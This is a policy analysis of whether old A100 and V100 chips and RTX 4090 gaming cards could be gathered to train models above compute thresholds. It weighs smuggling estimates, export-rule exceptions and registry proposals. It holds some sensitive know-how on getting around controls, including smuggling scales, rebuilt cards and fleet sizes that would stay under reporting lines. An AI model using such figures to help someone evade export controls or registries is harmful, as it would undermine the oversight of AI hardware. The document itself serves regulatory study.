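NVIDIA doesn't publish sales of individual gaming card models, so the RTX 4090 figure is a rough estimate based on data from the game store Steam. The card has appeared in around 1% of the computers in Steam's hardware survey, and Steam had about 130 million monthly users when it last published a figure. That suggests somewhat over a million cards. The survey misses cards bought only for AI work, and its participants may own better hardware than the average user.

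The V100 fleet is therefore the least realistic of the three. A buyer would need at least 40% of the V100s that still work, and possibly more than exist. A smaller fleet could run for longer, but even an 11-month run at 30% utilization would need 93,000 V100s, at least an eighth of those still working.

### Old chips in the total stock

The world has far more computing power than any reference fleet. Epoch AI estimated the stock of AI chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold a year. If the total has grown that much since then, it is now around 40 million. Each reference fleet is about 39,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.1% of that.

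The A100s still in use make up about 1% to 2% of the total, and the V100s well under 1%. Public records cover even fewer A100s. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, compared with 460,904 H100s and closely related chips. A single run on all 41,208 A100s at 30% utilization would take about 300 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they own a similar share of the A100s, they have an average of 110,000 to 410,000 each, which is enough or nearly enough for a reference fleet.

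These companies have the best chance of assembling the A100 fleet but the least need for it. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2025 the largest single data centre had 300,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilization, that site would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days.

An outside buyer would have to buy A100s as these companies retire them. Buying 124,000 within a year would take a large share of the supply coming onto the market, which would raise the price. Buying over several years would be easier, but the chips would lose value in storage.

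### The IAPS stockpiling study

The most detailed study of whether one buyer could gather enough gaming cards is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. American export controls on data-centre chips largely exempt high-end gaming cards, so the study estimated how many of them Chinese organisations could buy by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible. The estimate draws on simulations, earlier research and interviews with experts in distributed computing.

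The study has three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** The buyer imports cards legally and avoids buying so many that the United States tightens its controls. IAPS considers this likely if the controls on Chinese chip-making largely succeed and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much.
- **Massive investment:** The buyer spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thinks this is implausible, because imports on that scale would probably provoke new controls, and it treats the result as an upper limit.
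- **Improved enforcement:** The buyer has less access to legal cards and has to smuggle some.

IAPS concludes that a well-funded buyer could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or millions of gaming cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The RTX 4090 reference fleet of 117,000 cards is near the bottom of this range, so most of the outcomes IAPS describes would supply enough cards.

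IAPS found that a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and gave three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. The prices here give a similar result. At $1,599, an RTX 4090 has about five times as much FP16 speed per dollar as a new H100 did in 2024, and about 2.5 times as much in BF16.

IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would be about three times as fast as gaming cards in actual training in 2025, and five times as fast in 2035. It expected gaming cards to lose some efficiency because of their lower peak speed and memory bandwidth. It also listed practical problems with software drivers, the cards' shape and NVIDIA's licence, which forbids using the cards in data centres, but thought a substantial engineering effort could manage them.

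IAPS concluded that such a stockpile would be enough to develop significant AI capabilities, though not to keep up with the leading companies. It could be used to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS then expected for GPT-5. It would provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as the chips IAPS expected China to make. Whether anyone would build one depended mostly on how good and plentiful those Chinese chips became, and also on how easily Chinese companies could smuggle data-centre chips or rent them abroad.

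The threefold estimate overstates how well gaming cards would perform in a run of this size. An H100 has three times the RTX 4090's peak speed, so it would train three times as fast only if both chips reached the same utilization. But a fleet of RTX 4090s with 100 Gbit/s links reaches only about 16% on a trillion-parameter model, compared with about 35% for Meta's H100s on Llama 3.1 405B. By those figures, the H100 is between six and seven times as fast. A stockpile of a million cards might therefore do less work on one large model than IAPS expected, though it would still be useful for training many smaller models.

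### How the forecasts have held up

On paper, the speed gap between the newest AI chips and gaming cards has already passed the fivefold difference IAPS expected for 2035. The B200 has six times the peak 16-bit speed of the RTX 5090, the best gaming card of 2025, and Rubin has more than nine times. The comparison isn't exact, because IAPS estimated training speed and may have had a mixture of old and new chips in mind.

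The GPT-5 forecast is hard to check because OpenAI, which released the model in August 2025, hasn't said how much compute it took. The largest publicly known training run on gaming cards, Pluralis-8B, used roughly 1/800 of the compute estimated for GPT-4.

China's own chips have not improved fast enough to make gaming cards pointless. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre. By IAPS's reasoning, this slow progress should have encouraged Chinese companies to stockpile gaming cards.

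Smuggling has supplied China with better chips for this than consumer GPUs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents of data-centre chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Matching their peak 16-bit speed would take about two million RTX 4090s, and the links between them would be much slower.

Legal sales of better chips to China may further reduce the incentive to build training clusters from gaming cards. The United States has allowed some exports of the H200, an H100 with more memory. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales at the legal maximum would raise China's total processing power by over 250% compared with the projected level for 2026.

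### Smuggled chips

Three groups have estimated how many chips reach China through the grey market.

| Estimate | Period | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | about 140,000 | about 100,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

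The American think tank CNAS extrapolated its figure from known cases, and the true number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*). Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers claimed to have about 100,000 H100s in total, but Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

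Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled out of legal channels by adding up cases from indictments and news reports and adjusting for undetected cases. It assumed that authorities and journalists had found about 25% of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimated how many were sold in China by multiplying the number of vendors by how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

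The rough agreement between these estimates is only modest support for them, because the resale calculation follows the CNAS method, ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure, and some of the same chips appear in both sets of cases. The most solid number is the total of publicly alleged cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts haven't ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

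Of the roughly 157,000 chips that Epoch AI could count in these cases, fewer than 500 were in cases it lists as A100s. Its model allows for more, since it assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate. If all the others were A100s, smugglers would have moved between 29,000 and 45,000 of them that year, a quarter to a third of the A100 reference fleet, spread among many buyers.

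Smuggled chips also typically sell in small orders. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. Assembling even the 39,000 H100s for the run would take 130 to 195 orders of that size.

Two alleged schemes were much larger. In one, American prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

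The alleged Supermicro shipments alone would have been enough for three and a half reference fleets of H100s. They included many B200s, so anyone able to smuggle on that scale could probably get newer chips instead of A100s. Price isn't a reason to use old chips either. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and were delivered in weeks.

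### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Most high-end gaming cards are too thick to fit side by side in a server. According to IAPS, Chinese workshops rebuild cards to make them thinner or add memory, and resellers were stockpiling them. IAPS took this as evidence that Chinese organisations already used gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI work.

Sellers in China have offered RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount. A copy of the 0.91-trillion-parameter model would take about 305 of these cards instead of 609 standard ones, and each card would have more room for activations. But the rebuild doesn't speed up the links between cards, which are the main problem for a 10^26 FLOP run.

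There is no good public count of rebuilt cards. The reports show that small workshops can do the conversion and that buyers want the rebuilt cards, but converting 117,000 of them would take an industrial operation.

### What volunteers and miners have assembled

A developer could also try to borrow chips from thousands of owners. The largest example of people lending their computers for free is Folding@home, which uses them to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the threshold, and take about 16 months to reach 10^26.

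That is about the useful output of 24,500 RTX 4090s at 30% utilization, though the comparison is loose in both directions. Protein simulation mostly uses 32-bit arithmetic, so modern cards would be much faster at training, where they can use 16-bit tensor cores. But each volunteer's computer worked on its own piece of a simulation, while training has to combine everyone's results. Folding@home also reached its peak only briefly, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people had a special reason to help.

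Payment attracts far more hardware. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment and sites at about $30 billion, based on one mining company's figure of $30 million for each unit of computing power. If the whole network were as efficient as that company's machines, it would draw about 14 GW, or 75 times as much as the V100 fleet with overhead. Mining chips can't train a model because they do only one kind of calculation, but Epoch AI uses the network to show how much money a decentralised system can attract. It estimates that $30 billion would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could do a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

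Ethereum is a closer comparison for gaming cards, because people mined it on them until mining ended in September 2022. At its peak that year, the network did about as many calculations per second as ten million RTX 3080 gaming cards, released in 2020. Miners earned money for every hour their cards ran, and the cards hardly had to communicate with each other.

A sponsor could bring together far more than 117,000 gaming cards by paying their owners enough. A household RTX 4090 and its share of the computer draw about 650 W, which costs about 11 cents an hour at typical American household prices. The 281 million card-hours for the run would therefore cost owners about $31 million in electricity, and the sponsor would have to pay at least that. The sponsor would also need more card-hours to get an equally good model, because training over the internet loses some quality.

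## Which chips a rule must cover

Registration schemes, export controls and built-in governance features must each specify which chips they cover, whereas the state laws don't need to. Old data-centre chips and gaming cards are the hardest to classify.

### The coverage test

A line is good enough for a given threshold if no single actor could gather enough uncovered chips to pass it. In other words, a rule holds if

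uncovered chips one actor could gather × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds < threshold

The table applies this to three thresholds, assuming 30% utilization for 100 days. Model sizes follow the Chinchilla rule, and the failure intervals use Meta's Llama 3 rate. The last column is the number of A100s that probably still work, 0.8 to 2.9 million, divided by the number needed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | A100s | V100s | RTX 4090s | Model size (parameters) | Failure interval, A100 fleet | Fleets the surviving A100s could form |
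|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 124,000 | 309,000 | 117,000 | 910 billion | 24 minutes | 6 to 23 |
| 10^25 | 12,400 | 30,900 | 11,700 | 290 billion | 4 hours | 65 to 230 |
| 10^24 | 1,240 | 3,090 | 1,170 | 91 billion | 40 hours | 650 to 2,300 |

If a rule covered H100s and faster chips but not A100s, almost no one could get around it by doing a 10^26 FLOP training run on A100s. Only the largest cloud companies are likely to own the 124,000 A100s needed, and the rule would cover those companies anyway because of their newer chips. The largest documented A100 cluster, one of Meta's research clusters, had about 16,000.

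The margin is thinner if the owner can train for longer and use the chips more efficiently. At 50% utilization for a full year, about 20,300 A100s would reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the cluster OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. A regulator applying the test should assume long runs and good engineering, because a rule that stops only rushed or unskilled developers has little value.

A rule that doesn't cover A100s starts to fail at 10^25 FLOP. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, had more than 10,000 A100s in 2022, and 10,000 of them could perform 10^25 FLOP in 124 days at 30% utilization.

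A rule that leaves out A100s and V100s fails badly at 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s, which could do 10^24 FLOP in about four months. The 448 A100s at the University of Illinois could do it in about nine months. OpenAI's 10,000 V100s would have needed only about seven weeks, even at the low utilization of the GPT-3 run.

A smaller run also avoids most of the problems that make old chips awkward at 10^26. A model with 91 billion parameters fits on 19 A100s, compared with 183 for the 10^26 model, and the fleet would have a failure every day or two instead of every 24 minutes. The fleet would also be smaller than the 3,072 A100s on which NVIDIA reached 52% of peak. At 50% utilization, about 740 A100s would be enough, so the 1,240 in the table is a cautious figure. The 124,000 figure for 10^26, however, depends on the network and failure recovery working well at a size that nobody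 has tested with these chips.

### Better algorithms lower the bar

The coverage test uses a fixed amount of compute, but governments care about compute because of the abilities it makes possible, and the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of this fall that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

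At the slowest of these rates, matching the capability of a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2030. The number of A100s needed to do this in 100 days would fall from 124,000 to about 14,000 and then 1,500. At the fastest rate, it would fall to about 2,100 within a year. With a range this wide, nobody can say with confidence how many years a given cutoff will last.

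A fixed threshold still covers more models every year because training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 165 will exceed 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore places duties on a growing number of developers, but it also misses a growing number of models that are as capable as those it once covered.

A model's abilities can also improve without a larger training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the 1,240-chip row of the table. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it do more computation on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that thresholds might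 still work if they covered both models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose post-training lets them benefit from the extra computation.

Proposals usually deal with better algorithms by lowering the compute threshold. Under the agreement proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency could reduce its compute limit to compensate for algorithmic improvements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the FLOP figure without a full vote of Parliament.

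Lowering the threshold makes older chips relevant. A regulator who moves from 10^26 to 10^24 has to watch fleets a hundred times smaller, and about a hundred times as many such fleets of A100s are possible. Limits on compute probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps would slow it dramatically.

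### Lines based on cluster speed

Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that introduced the 10^26 figure, also required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast links between its machines and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 101,000 H100s, 320,000 A100s or 800,000 V100s.

The order's reporting line for clusters was too high to catch every cluster that could train a model at its own reporting threshold. A 10^26 FLOP run that lasts 100 days at 30% utilization needs a peak of only about 3.9 × 10^19 operations per second. None of the three reference fleets would have reached the line, and a cluster just below it could have finished the run in 39 days. To catch a run of a full year, the line would have had to be near 10^19, a tenth of the actual figure. The owner of a cluster below the line would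 still have had to report the model, because that duty applied whatever the hardware, but the government would have had no separate record of the cluster to check the report against.

The most ambitious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, sets its threshold thousands of times lower. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Owners would have to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work together on the same job.

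The peak speed limit equals about 51 A100s, 127 V100s or 48 RTX 4090s. The definition also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount on 16 H100s, and a cluster that exceeds either limit has to register. Older data-centre chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so they reach the memory limit first. The table takes its prices for used A100s and V100s from the cost estimates above.

| Chip | Chips that exceed the speed limit | Chips that exceed the memory limit | Price of the smallest cluster that must register |
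|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 17 | 17 | about $500,000 |
| A100, 80 GB | 51 | 17 | $58,000 to $87,000 |
| V100, 32 GB | 127 | 41 | $13,000 to $41,000 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 48 | 54 | $77,000 to $120,000 |

Scher and colleagues defend the memory limit partly by arguing that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. That defence is much weaker for old chips. Three standard A100 servers would exceed the limit, and so would six V100 servers that together cost less than a new car. Many university departments probably own that much hardware. The limit wouldn't affect gamers, since hardly anyone has 48 RTX 4090s at home.

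For a single cluster, the line passes the coverage test by a wide margin. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Seventeen A100s, which have to use 16-bit arithmetic, would take about 20 years to reach 10^24 at 30% utilization. It is less clear how many chips would stay in groups too small to register. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once owners have registered their clusters, but they don't give a number.

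The threshold would also have to fall over time to keep guarding against the same abilities. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so the cluster size that needs monitoring would shrink by the same factor. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would be about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. An ordinary computer with two RTX 4090s exceeds 0.6. Scher and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be wrong in any case. This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict AI research as well as chips.

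### Export rules and gaming cards

American export rules cover chips by type, based on each chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies. An H100 scores 15,824, an RTX 4090 about 5,290, an A100 4,992 and a V100 about 2,000. The main threshold is 4,800, with lower ones for chips that are fast for their area. The V100 falls below all of them, so the rules on advanced chips don't apply to it.

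The RTX 4090 scores higher than the A100 but faces looser US export rules. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened its rules on advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The same set of changes created an exception for chips that manufacturers don't design or market for data centres.

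According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), BIS later split the exception in two. Exporters selling eligible chips to China must notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether they can go ahead. For a second group of countries, exporters don't need to give notice.

IAPS recommended keeping the distinction between data-centre and gaming chips for now. It argued that any precise technical definition would invite chip designers to build products just inside its limits, and that nobody had proposed one that would hold up. It wanted BIS to watch the flow of gaming cards and to refuse the gaming-chip exception to blacklisted buyers and for any future card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads.

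The distinction appears to have survived two changes in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and Macau. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the change applies to chips that perform at or below the level of the H200. The A100 performs well below the H200, so BIS now judges applications to send A100s to China case by case.

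A second rule, on remote access, took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the licence exceptions it removed, and the two that gaming cards use aren't among them. President Trump defended leaving less advanced chips alone, saying "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

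The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is 758 H100s or about 2,400 A100s. A cluster of that size would do about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization and would need 14 years to reach 10^26. The rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centres. For the chips and customers it covers, its threshold is therefore close to the 10^24 row of the coverage test and less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in the 2023 order.

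It can also cover chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts using them for restricted customers. Data centres that already served such customers at this scale had 90 days to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Few other rules apply to chips that are already installed. But this one depends on who uses the chips, so it doesn't cover A100s that an American or European company runs for itself. It also leaves out V100s.

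Going by chip count alone, the exception for gaming cards fails the coverage test at 10^26 FLOP, because the run needs 117,000 cards and IAPS thought a determined buyer could collect hundreds of thousands. With realistic network links, though, that fleet would be slow and hard to run. The exception is harder to defend at 10^24 FLOP. If 1,600 RTX 4090s matched the 22% utilization of the Pluralis-8B run, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The model would be about ten times larger than Pluralis-8B, so that utilization is a guess, though a plausible one.

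### Hardware features and the installed base

Some proposals would build enforcement into the chip itself. Barnett suggests requiring new AI chips to have a feature, which owners could not switch off, that makes them prove their location securely to keep working. Other designs would show whether a chip is training a model or only running one. These proposals apply to future chips, so a rule that relied on them alone would not cover any existing chip.

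Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) estimate that features able to withstand covert tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months. Scher and colleagues, writing more than a year later, saw no significant progress and kept the estimate. Producing new chips with the features might take another four years. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting old chips could take only one to two years, but only if governments already know where those chips are.

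Manufacturers will keep selling chips without secure features until those features arrive. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing about 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 270 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, and A100s will make up at most 0.3% of that. By the time secure features arrive, most of the uncovered chips will be ones that count as new today, which are much better suited to a 10^26 FLOP run than A100s.

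Old chips could stay useful for a long time. If the average A100 lasts nine years, many of those sold in 2021 and 2022 will still work around 2030.

Electricity is the stronger reason to retire older chips. An A100 uses about 2.7 times as much power as a B200 for the same peak speed, so a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $19 million in electricity on A100s instead of $7 million. That matters to a cloud company with limited power and space, but much less to someone who can't get newer chips. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, and the electricity cost falls with it. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the $19 million would fall to about $2 million in two years.

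An old fleet therefore falls further behind the frontier every year, even though the models it can train get better. In 2026, a fleet of 12,400 A100s would need about 1,000 days to do 10^26 FLOP. By 2028, if algorithms keep improving at that rate, the same fleet could train an equally capable model in about 110 days.

### How much old chips should worry a regulator

AI hardware researchers disagree about which chips a rule must cover, largely because some focus on the most advanced models at any given time and others on a fixed level of danger.

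The case for watching only large modern data centres is that they are easy to detect and belong to a few organisations, an argument Kryś and colleagues credit to Sastry and colleagues (2024). Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, apply it to training across several sites in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They point to research showing that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even when all of a company's sites are counted together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power.

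The evidence on old chips fits this view at 10^26 FLOP. A100s are only 1% to 2% of the world's AI computing power, and any regulator would already know about the companies best able to assemble 124,000 of them. Frontier runs also keep growing, so a 10^26 FLOP run finished on A100s in 2027 would use less than a tenth of the compute informally estimated for the largest models of 2026. Heim and Pilz say less about what happens when a thousand companies can train a model that only a dozen could train today.

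Kryś and colleagues worry more about whether anyone can detect or stop a training run than about how many chips it uses. Governments can inspect a data centre and order its owner to switch it off. In a fully decentralised run, volunteers' computers would coordinate directly, so no single company would be responsible and there would be no obvious place to intervene. They acknowledge that no project is fully decentralised yet, and that low-communication methods change how developers use chips without reducing how many they need. The largest companies can adopt the same methods, and export controls still work.

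Past runs suggest that this concern applies closer to 10^24 FLOP than to 10^26. Covenant-72B, the largest run over the internet so far, used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and its contributors had new chips. Frontier-scale training across many small sites looks possible but would cost billions of dollars, so the likely candidates are governments and very large companies. Export controls and purchase records already give regulators some information about both.

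Kryś and colleagues also suggest that export controls pay more attention to memory speed and the links between chips inside servers, since these determine how useful a chip is for large training runs. This would do little about old chips, because the A100 already has fast links and a lot of memory bandwidth for its computing speed, and its buyers have had it for years.

Scher and colleagues argue for registering old chips even if new ones will soon far outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A100s, for example, make up a tiny share of the world's computing power, but there are enough of them for at least 650 simultaneous runs of 10^24 FLOP. Barnett adds that new chips are much easier to track than old ones, because a handful of factories make nearly all new chips, and that old chips may become impossible to track once they have spread widely.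 He wants governments to start now, because nobody will be able to tell in advance when it will be too late.

Whether a registry should reach down to 41 second-hand V100s depends on how dangerous a 10^24 FLOP model is. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses, and count 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If she is right, such a registry would burden universities for an uncertain benefit. But Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to make 10^24 FLOP models dangerous within a few years, in which case leaving those chips out would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

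A registry can start with the largest data centres and work down. Scher and colleagues describe one that would first cover data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then those with more than 10,000 a month later, and then smaller ones. They think intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. The A100 reference fleet is about 39,000 H100-equivalents, so it would have to register in the second round. An A100 fleet for 10^25 FLOP is about 3,900 H100-equivalents, and one for 10^24 is about 390, a size that Scher and colleagues are unsure anyone could find.
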